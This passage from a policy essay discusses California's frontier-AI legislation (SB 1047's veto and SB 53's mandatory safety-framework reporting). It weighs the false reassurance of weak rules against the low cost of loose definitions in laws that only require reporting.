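Legislators have made the same choice about AI. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the state then passed SB 53. Leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 is weak, but it made that reporting compulsory, and lawmakers can strengthen an existing law more easily than they can pass a new one.

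However, a weak rule can make people feel safer than they are. A company might cite its published framework as proof of oversight even if no outsider has tested its models. Whether this false sense of safety outweighs the benefits of a weak rule is unclear, because nobody knows what laboratories would have done from 2017 to 2024 without the pathogen framework.

The case for an imperfect trigger depends mostly on what happens when it is wrong. A vague definition that stops tuberculosis research may make patients wait longer for a drug, while one that makes an AI company write an unnecessary report wastes some staff time. California and New York can therefore tolerate loose wording as long as their laws mainly require companies to publish and report. The same wording would be much more dangerous in a law that let the government block a training run, a power Amodei wants Congress to create.
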